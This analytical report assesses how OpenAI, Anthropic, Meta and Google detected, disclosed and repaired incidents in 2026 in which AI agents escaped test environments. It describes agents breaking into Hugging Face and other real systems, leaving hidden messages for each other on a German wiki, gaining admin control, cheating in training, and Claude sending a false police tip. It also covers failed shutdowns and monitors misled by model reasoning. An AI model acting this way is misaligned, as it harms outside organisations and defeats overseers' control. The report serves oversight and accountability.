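- **The ban on retaliation.** It depends on OpenAI's own view of its motives. The company says that it did not dismiss anyone for raising concerns, and if it is the only judge of that, the ban protects nobody in a disputed case.
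- **Channels for raising concerns.** The two employees who warned about security reached top executives, so the difficulty was not in being heard. A hotline doesn't oblige anyone to delay a release.
- **State law.** California's protection for whistleblowers covers reports to managers and the authorities, but METR is neither.
- **Oversight committees.** The researchers sent them the letter after losing their jobs. An outside review of a dismissal before it took effect would have been more useful, at least for staff who work with the company's own investigators.

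The answers to the eight questions fit the exit terms better than the dismissals, because OpenAI doesn't accept that the dismissals were a mistake.

| Question | Exit terms, 2024 | Dismissals, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who detected it? | Departing staff and Vox | The researchers and The Wall Street Journal |
| 2. How long from first internal signal to containment? | More than a year after Altman signed the papers; about a week after Vox's report | OpenAI has defended the dismissals |
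| 3. Who could stop it, and did they? | Executives did, once the terms were public | Executives could have; who decided is unclear |
| 4. When did the lab tell those affected? | Within about a week of Vox's report | At once, but only orally, according to Korbak |
| 5. When did it tell the public? | The day after Vox's report | When the Journal reported the dismissals |
| 6. Did the first account survive? | Altman's is in doubt | OpenAI has added to it; nobody outside can check it |
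| 7. What access did outside reviewers get? | The SEC received a complaint | No known review |
| 8. Did the repair hold? | Yes, as far as outsiders can tell | Too early to say |

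## OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got past their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems. By then, people at OpenAI had been seeing warning signs for more than six weeks. They let a test continue after an alarm in June, and in July they restarted testing two days after discovering that agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's own systems. When they finally realised that the models had attacked Hugging Face, they told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day.

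OpenAI's quick disclosure is weaker evidence of candour than it seems, because Hugging Face already had a clue that pointed to the company. OpenAI stayed silent for weeks about a separate incident that outsiders had not yet traced to it. Because of its repairs, OpenAI now notices escapes much faster, but the repairs did not prevent another escape in September.

### Decisions before the intrusion

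On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security alarm went off, and responders traced it to agents in a test of hacking skills | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
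| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, then rebuilt it |
| 7 July | It had closed the weaknesses it knew about | It restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | It did not know that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had hacked it | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
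| 19 July | Another alarm went off | It investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | It found the link to Hugging Face | It told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |
| 21 July | It had preliminary findings | It told the public |

About 55 days passed between the first sighting and the end of the tests, but only one day between finding the link and publishing it. The 55-day figure is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because the agents that the team saw in May were in training and unrelated to the hacking test. But the alarm on 27 June did concern that test, and OpenAI stopped it 23 days later, 15 days after finding that agents had taken over one of its own services.

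OpenAI recorded the advice of 27 June in a single sentence and gave no reason for it. One likely reason is that the test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can hack, so responders who traced the hacking alarm to it may have concluded that the models were simply doing their assignment. But the responders had also discovered that agents were using an internal service to leave each other messages, which wasn't part of the test. OpenAI would probably have lost little more than a repeatable test run by stopping.

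The restart on 7 July is easier to defend. OpenAI had closed the known weaknesses and told the software's maker about one of them, and the agents' first few attempts to get out of the rebuilt service had failed. But by 8 July agents were back on the internet, and OpenAI didn't notice for 11 days. It had treated the takeover as a software fault and put the models that found the fault, unchanged, back into the same kind of test.

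Before the intrusion, OpenAI also had automated monitors checking its models' written reasoning on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. Extending them to the tests before the restart would have been an obvious precaution. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI has since improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

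The failure to act in May could have affected the model, because training rewards cheating that nobody catches. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the intrusion. It thinks the training may have made the model more likely to behave this way in tests. If so, stopping the run in May might have produced a safer model as well as fixed the faults in OpenAI's systems.

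### Why the warnings did not reach leaders

OpenAI wrote in August that the leaders who handled the takeover on 5 July didn't know about the agents' messages or see why they mattered. This is plausible for the sighting in May, since something one team notices during training may never reach the people who deal with security. It is harder to understand for the alarm on 27 June, because the on-call responders had themselves traced the messages. Eight days later, their findings still hadn't reached the people in charge of incident response.

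One cause was that no team was clearly responsible for the problem. Researchers handle a model that breaks rules during training, while security staff handle one that takes over a server. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents' behaviour didn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. Each team could therefore have assumed that another was dealing with it.

The rules also seem to have been vague, since OpenAI promised clearer ones after the intrusion, covering when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

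Familiarity probably made things worse. OpenAI describes cheating as common in all the most advanced models, so its staff had often seen it without serious consequences, which is how normalization of deviance begins. The takeover of 5 July was a near miss for the outside world. OpenAI restarted so soon that it seems to have treated the takeover as a disaster avoided. In Dillon and Tinsley's research, interpreting near misses that way made people less careful.

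The timing may also have contributed. The alarm in June came on a Saturday, and OpenAI discovered the takeover on the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend. On weekends, on-call employees may have to make decisions that their managers would normally make, though OpenAI hasn't said it was short of staff on either day.

The New York Times reported that executives had already ignored a security warning from two employees. Better channels wouldn't have fixed that, and all these explanations depend on leaders acting once they knew. The public evidence doesn't establish whether poor channels or leaders' failure to act on warnings mattered more in June and July, but restarting hacking tests within two days of a takeover suggests that the company was in a hurry.

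Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that the intrusion followed from a series of decisions by employees, including whether to supervise an untested model and how quickly to restart the tests. It adds that OpenAI had made commitments to state attorneys general about this kind of decision. Although the campaign is hostile to OpenAI, the company's own dates support the campaign's emphasis on employees' decisions. The technical report calls the agents' behaviour the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which fits poorly with three warnings in six weeks.

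### How candid the disclosure was

OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what its models had done if the agents had not also attacked its own systems. Those attacks set off the alarm on 19 July, and while investigating them, responders found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files. When OpenAI asked about the passwords on 20 July, Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its own investigation.

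Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to Not For Private Gain, and could probably have traced it to OpenAI eventually. OpenAI therefore had little chance of keeping its role secret, and its disclosure was largely forced. But it could have waited a week for its lawyers, or waited for Hugging Face to identify it. An expert quoted by Scientific American thought some companies might not have been as forthcoming. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, though his statement appeared in OpenAI's own announcement.

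The company released its account in stages:

- **21 July:** In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test. It called its findings preliminary.
- **28 July:** It added that the models had used other people's accounts on four more services during the attack, and a few others during other tests.
- **5 August:** At Black Hat, a security conference, it described how the agents had coordinated. It also described earlier incidents in training and the later attack on its own systems.
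- **26 August:** It published the technical report and blog post, with the sighting in May and the advice of 27 June.

OpenAI was right to publish early and add details later, because other companies needed to know quickly that such attacks were possible. It later admitted it should have done the same for the Medicare breach. But it disclosed the human decisions last, 36 days after the first announcement. In July it described the test environment as "highly isolated" without mentioning that agents had been getting out of its research systems since May. The people who wrote the announcement may not have known this yet.

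Some of the early statements were accurate but narrow. On 28 July, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. Four weeks later, it disclosed in the technical report that a model from the same family as Astra, its next major model, had taken part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI stressed that this was a separate model whose later training was different, and that the company had never intended to release it. Even so, readers of the July statement would probably have concluded that OpenAI's upcoming products had no connection to the incident.

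The July update also said that OpenAI had deactivated the main model. The next day, the company found another version from the same family still running and shut it down. The discovery suggests that OpenAI didn't have a complete list of where its most dangerous models were in use, though it doesn't make the July statement false.

Fortune (2026) said the August report contained only a few new items, since OpenAI had already published many of the details. The most important details OpenAI left out are what the team that noticed the problem in May did next, why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, who approved the restart, and whether anyone objected.

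The two documents also differ on how much OpenAI was at fault. In the technical report, the company wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, it wrote that they "should have". OpenAI admitted a mistake only in the second wording. It said it was still reviewing how its staff had detected and responded to the problem, so it may have chosen the weaker wording because the review wasn't finished. It would also have known that lawyers for any future plaintiff would read the report.

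### What METR and Redwood could review

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour, and the two organisations published a 91-page report on the same day as OpenAI's own. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* quotes them as saying they took no payment for it. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They had planned for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to see more data. METR (2026) wrote that OpenAI's willingness to share broader datasets greatly strengthened the report.

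The review's main weakness was its scope. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that OpenAI set 7 to 13 July as the period to examine. The noze article gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, but also reports that most of the work concerned those seven days. The reviewers' own description, reposted by beSpacific (2026), says the scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs.

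The seven-day window ran from the day the tests restarted until three days before Hugging Face announced the hack, so it left out the sighting in May, the advice of 27 June, the takeover of 5 July and everything OpenAI did once it knew. The reviewers counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The reviewers could establish in detail what the agents had done, but not why nobody at OpenAI stopped them.

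A narrow scope made some sense, because METR and Redwood specialise in how AI models behave, and reviewing seven days of events is quicker than reviewing three months. OpenAI also had CrowdStrike, a security company, check its main findings. But CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep such work legally confidential. It didn't publish its own report alongside the others, so the public has no independent account of the decisions that mattered most.

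The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR later asked for outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. By then METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

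OpenAI has since offered broader access. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors, outside groups that evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. The terms cover disputes over scope, publication and discussions with employees. Discussions with employees matter because METR's former contact at OpenAI was among the researchers the company dismissed in October. The next serious incident will show whether assessors may ask who decided to keep a test running.

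### Incidents that came out in September

On 4 September, outside researchers revealed that in the spring OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a German programming wiki that anyone can edit, and used it to leave messages for one another. tbreak (2026) reports that the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May, first succeeded on 24 May, and eventually made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki. Its volunteer moderators spent June deleting the edits, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*.

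OpenAI officials had known for weeks that the company's agents had hijacked a German website, according to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, a Reuters report based partly on two people familiar with the matter. The report says they kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. They probably knew before 26 August, when OpenAI published its supposedly full account of how its agents had come to attack another company. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, points out that the case closely resembled the Hugging Face one. In both, agents set up a message board without permission, on the wiki in one case and on one of OpenAI's own services in the other.

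Willison, who had praised OpenAI's frankness over GPT-4o, asked whether the company had tried to cover this up. The explanation may be innocent, since the agents did much less damage to the wiki than to Hugging Face, and OpenAI was reviewing many records and may have wanted to publish everything together. But OpenAI disclosed its findings about Hugging Face in stages, which shows that it was willing to publish unfinished findings.

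The wiki incident is a better test of OpenAI's candour than the Hugging Face intrusion, because no outsider had publicly connected the edits to OpenAI and the company could choose whether to disclose them. It kept quiet, as it had in 2023 when a hacker stole its secrets, and the public again found out from somebody else. The people who ran the wiki had a stronger claim to be told than the public did in 2023, because they were cleaning up the edits.

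Within a week of the Reuters report, independent researchers had identified at least 12 more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had acted without permission (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). By late September OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of further incidents. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that in others agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

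In July OpenAI had mentioned only "a small number of cases" in which its models used other people's accounts. That may have been an honest summary of what it had found by then, but the later total shows how little weight a company's early estimate of a problem's extent deserves. It also shows that OpenAI became more open once outsiders were looking. Other labs had such problems too. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, recounts incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer.

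### The August pause and the delay of Astra

OpenAI's first response went beyond fixing the weaknesses the agents had used. Immediately after the intrusion, it stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. By 25 July, it had ended all training and use of the main model involved. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

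According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also pointed to its Astra model. On 7 August, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. At that level, its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, require it to slow development until it has suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand testing before any release and pause internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

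The dates suggest that the Hugging Face intrusion mattered more than OpenAI implied. Kahn reports that the pause in training began in late July, but OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only on 6 August. Astra therefore can't explain why the pause started, though it may explain why some of the restrictions lasted. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards in response to the intrusion and, separately, to Astra.

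The decision on Astra was more voluntary than the pause. No outsider could have known the results of OpenAI's internal tests, and a company in a hurry might have interpreted the cautious standard "cannot rule out" differently. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the critical level and that it needed stronger safeguards.

The new monitoring also required substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% of the amount used by the model activity it covered. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

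This August rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when the on-call staff seem to have let the test continue because they found no reason to stop it. The rule would have required a reason to continue, and calling the activity harmless wouldn't have been enough, because the alarm wasn't false. But the rule would have helped only if OpenAI's systems had ranked the alert among the most serious, and the June alert came from an ordinary security tool.

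### The escape of 20 September

The first known test of the repairs came about a month after OpenAI announced them. On 20 September, an agent in training on a search task reached the public internet and sent questions to a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about two and a half more hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

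OpenAI had documented its assumptions in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the safety case assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it.

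Kahn concludes that the August improvements were insufficient. This is clearly true of the restrictions on internet access, since the escape happened again. But OpenAI stopped the tests less than three hours after the first internal sighting in September, compared with about 55 days in the summer. As far as anyone knows, the harm was also far smaller in September.

The failed shutdown is more worrying than the escape. The August rule gave staff 30 minutes to act on a serious alert, so they should have stopped the run even after the automatic system failed to, but it ran for five times that long. Perhaps the alert didn't reach anyone, or the people who received it hesitated or couldn't stop the run. Each of these problems would need a different fix.

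OpenAI reacted much more cautiously than in July. After stopping the affected run, it paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It said it would wait until it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had tried to break the system in other ways. The pause lasted until 1 October, 11 days after the escape. OpenAI had resumed testing two days after the takeover on 5 July, which was more serious.

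OpenAI also disclosed the escape within five days, although a few questions to a public chatbot would have been easy to hide. The disclosure is probably the best evidence of candour in the episode. But earlier that week Transluce had reported signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI hadn't answered Fortune's questions about this. Kahn notes that the escape OpenAI described may not have been the only one that weekend.

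### Answers to the eight questions

| Question | Hugging Face intrusion | German wiki | 20 September escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who detected it? | Hugging Face; OpenAI found its own role later | Moderators saw the edits; how OpenAI learned of them is unknown | OpenAI's monitoring |
| 2. How long from first internal signal to containment? | About 55 days | Unknown | About two and a half hours |
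| 3. Who could stop it, and did they? | On-call staff advised against stopping in June; OpenAI stopped the tests in July | Unknown | The automatic shutdown failed; OpenAI stopped the run later |
| 4. When did the lab tell those affected? | The day it found the link | Unknown | Unknown for the chatbot's owner |
| 5. When did it tell the public? | The next day | Not before researchers and Reuters did | Five days later |
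| 6. Did the first account survive? | Mostly, but it left out the earlier warnings | It gave the public none | Yes, so far |
| 7. What access did outside reviewers get? | Six days on site, mostly to study one week of the agents' behaviour | No known review | No known review |
| 8. Did the repair hold? | Detection improved, but an agent escaped again | Same as for the intrusion | Too early to say |

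### The November rules

During and after the September pause, OpenAI replaced many of its emergency measures with permanent rules. It proposed on 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that no lab should continue a major reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. It described full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as an "aspirational north star". Writing down assumptions doesn't guarantee that they hold, but after the September escape it let OpenAI see at once which one had failed.

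*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI cut off live internet access for training its most advanced models. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new system to look for weaknesses. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, by OpenAI, describes how they found new routes to the internet and ways for supposedly isolated agents to communicate. It is reassuring that OpenAI is now looking for such gaps itself instead of waiting for an agent in training to use one, although it found these in a system it had already strengthened.

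On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets rules for each stage from research to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training jobs must stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools.

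A 35-second limit would be a large improvement on two and a half hours if it works. But the shutdown that failed in September was also supposed to be automatic, so the figure means little until OpenAI has shown that the system works during a real escape, or at least in unannounced drills. A faster shutdown also wouldn't have solved the problem in June, when on-call staff could have recommended stopping the test and chose not to.

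The safety cases and reviews are more relevant to the restart on 7 July, because they require somebody to argue that a run is safe before it continues. Their value depends on who judges the argument and whether that person can refuse without harming their career. At OpenAI, safety reviewers advise the leadership, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. This resembles NASA, where safety staff depended on the organisation they were meant to check. The Next Web reports that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team within weeks of the intrusion. This may have been a reorganisation, since an employee titled RSI Preparedness Lead was still announcing safety decisions in late September.

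No escape from the new training system is publicly known. But the system has been running for only about two months, and it took more than three months for the public to learn that OpenAI's agents had been writing on the German wiki.

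## Anthropic's search for similar incidents in its own records

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own test records and found that its models had also acted on real organisations' systems without permission. It told the public within a week, although the organisations it had contacted hadn't noticed anything. This is the best evidence of candour in any of the Anthropic cases so far. But Anthropic had held the records for months and examined them closely only after a rival's failure, which is evidence of poor monitoring.

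### The first week

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives this sequence:

- **23 July:** Anthropic started reviewing its tests of Claude's hacking skills, looking for any in which the model might have reached the internet. It found some that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests.
- **24 July:** It had identified three incidents.
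- **27 July:** It notified Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, and began contacting the three organisations affected.
- **30 July:** It published its report.

The review covered 141,006 test runs, and the three incidents came from six of them. In each case Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the model did have access and acted on real systems. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation when it published.

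Six runs in 141,006 are easy to miss when only a sample is reviewed. Anthropic later said it had monitored some high-risk tests closely, but had generally used automated tools to review only a sample of transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) after a test. A random 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs (1 − 0.9⁶), and a 1% sample about 6%. When Anthropic searched the whole set, it found all six in about a day, so it had missed them mainly because it hadn't done a full search earlier.

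In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. The oldest incident in the July report also dated from April. The company admitted on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that "what this work missed was evaluations", above all those that outside companies ran. Anthropic may have guarded its own systems much more carefully because a test built around a fictional company contains nothing worth stealing and so looks harmless.

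The August post also disclosed that Anthropic had paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of it had resumed by then. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI had already announced its own pause. That probably made Anthropic's less awkward to admit.

### What the first account missed

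Anthropic's July report was incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside review that METR had not yet begun, the company found a set that its first search had missed. They came from tests that also had internet access. In one of these, which Anthropic ran in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems, making it the fourth incident. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September and said it had used AI agents for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to publish quickly.

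The company also changed its explanation. In July it mostly blamed the faulty test rather than the models' behavior, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had taken the real systems for part of the exercise, and that this was arguably reasonable. In September it concluded that the models themselves had two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. They interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

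The new explanation rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted its models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to judge the systems real. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

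The experiments also weakened one of Anthropic's reasons for "cautious optimism" in the July report, which was that the newest of the three models had stopped once it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic reran that model, it usually carried on, so its stopping may have been luck. Later models did better in a simulated version of one incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the later models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

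These errors mostly favoured Anthropic. The July report listed four ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and two of them (that the fault was mainly operational, and that the newest model had stopped) look much weaker after the September assessment. The report also didn't mention that one model had deleted records belonging to a real company. First explanations can also keep circulating after they are corrected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article about the September assessment, still explained the cause by saying that the environment had accidentally lied to the model "and the model believed it", although Anthropic had just withdrawn that claim.

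Even so, Anthropic corrected itself within six weeks, and the correction made its own models look worse. Outside evidence may have prompted it. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. The Institute had turned internet access on deliberately, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain these runs.

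### The wider search and METR's access

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. These included transcripts from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

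A search that finds all four known incidents is probably good at finding others like them, but it may be worse at finding different kinds. Using Claude as the reviewer is also a risk. Anthropic tested a separate set of monitors that read a model's reasoning, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The search did catch that incident, but a similar argument might have misled Claude elsewhere.

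METR's access should help with this, because its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. METR has much broader access here than in the review of the Hugging Face attack, in which it and Redwood mostly studied one week of the agents' behaviour. If METR uses this access fully, it can ask Anthropic's staff why nobody noticed the incidents, as well as what the models did. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks. Anthropic wrote that it intended to give METR as much time as it needed, but any extension requires both sides to agree, so Anthropic could still end the investigation early by refusing one.

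### The false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a group of less serious incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted forms on real websites when it shouldn't have, for example, and had got round restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. (The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) lists the White House among the organisations affected, which seems to be a misreading of that sentence.)

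The false tip attracted the most attention. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote in the tip that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, buy things or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

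The tip did little damage, because it was marked as spam and no detective saw it. The police were angrier about the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it. They called the delay "unacceptable" and said that the case involved "real victims, grieving families". Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police had known nothing about the tip until Anthropic contacted them.

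Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. (Anthropic's own report gives 8 October, when the two sides met.) Neither California's nor New York's law on reporting serious incidents covered a false tip. If they had, nine days would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's 72-hour one. Anthropic wrote that it had told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. OpenAI had apologised for also putting its review before notification when it waited a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Anthropic's wait was much shorter, but the police didn't need a finished review to check their records.

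Claude sent the tip five days before Anthropic began its July review, so it was an incident that Anthropic's searches had missed rather than a recurrence. Either the test fell outside the 481 million transcripts, or the search covered it and nobody recognised the problem. Anthropic had been looking mainly for break-ins, and a false statement to the police is a different kind of harm.

After finding the tip, Anthropic shut down the test that had produced it. It then turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This is a stronger fix than adding another monitor, because a model without a connection can't contact the police even if no one is watching. But it covers only evaluations, and in one of the other October cases Claude got round a fee for government data during ordinary internal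 use, while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. Anthropic said it was moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment.

Anthropic was also more careful about motives than it had been in July. It wrote that Claude "appears" to have been producing example content without trying to mislead anyone, and that this assessment might change. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, one of the groups that now assess OpenAI's models, called the voluntary disclosure encouraging and said it underlined the need for independent verification.

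### What other labs disclosed

Irregular tested models for several labs, and the same problems in its tests affected more than one of them, so their responses to similar news at about the same time can be compared. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that the company had notified all the relevant labs in late July. Anthropic had contacted Irregular on 27 July, so Anthropic's search probably led to at least some of those warnings.

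Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August, six days after Anthropic, which had already taken most of the embarrassment of going first. Meta said that Irregular had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) adds that, according to sources quoted by The Information, the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered the other company's internal systems. Meta was still investigating at the time.

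Google first commented publicly on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal approached it, and confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* accuses Google of keeping this quiet "for months", but if Google first heard from Irregular in late July, it had known for about seven weeks. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said it had made sure the companies knew, and that Gemini had caused no damage and had stopped once it determined that the systems were real.

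Google said it stayed silent about the incidents because it didn't consider them an example of misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026). This is a weak reason. Anthropic also thought in July that its incidents were mainly operational, and it published them anyway. It later learned that it had been wrong about the cause, which is a reason to publish incidents before their cause is settled. Google's incidents do sound milder than Anthropic's, but outsiders can judge them only from Google's account.

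Sabin names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as labs whose models had such incidents in Irregular's tests. xAI's absence from the list is not evidence that Grok is better contained, because xAI may not have used Irregular, may have had no incidents, or may not have looked.

Meta's and Google's statements concern Irregular's tests and don't describe a wider search of their own records. OpenAI did review its records after the Hugging Face attack and acknowledged dozens more incidents, though outside researchers found some of the websites first. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs known to have searched widely, have therefore disclosed the most incidents, much like the more open hospital units Edmondson studied.

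On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes the report's warning that the problem is "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". Tens of thousands of investigations doesn't mean tens of thousands of break-ins, because labs have to investigate many cases that turn out to be trivial. Anthropic's search, for example, flagged 9.2 million transcripts but confirmed only four serious incidents. Even so, the number of serious incidents could be high. If there were 20,000 cases and one in a hundred proved serious, that would make 200, more than the labs had disclosed between them.

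### Answers to the eight questions

| Question | Incidents in hacking tests | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who detected it? | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic |
| 2. How long from first internal signal to containment? | Same day, but the oldest incident dated from January | Unclear, but the tip was ten weeks old when Anthropic found it |
| 3. Who could stop it, and did they? | Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests | Anthropic shut down the test, then cut off internet access |
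| 4. When did the lab tell those affected? | From 27 July, three days after identifying the first three incidents | Nine days after finding the tip |
| 5. When did it tell the public? | 30 July; 9 September for the fourth incident | 9 October |
| 6. Did the first account survive? | No; it missed an incident and was too kind to the models | Yes, so far |
| 7. What access did outside reviewers get? | METR got broad access | No known review |
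| 8. Did the repair hold? | Too early to say | Too early to say |

### A voluntary search or a late one

Anthropic's admirers can point out that no law required the search and that the company could probably have kept the results quiet for some time, as Google did for about seven weeks. Anthropic instead told organisations that had noticed nothing, and published the results three days later. This July disclosure is much better evidence of candour than the company's admission of its leaks in March, which came only after outsiders had found them.

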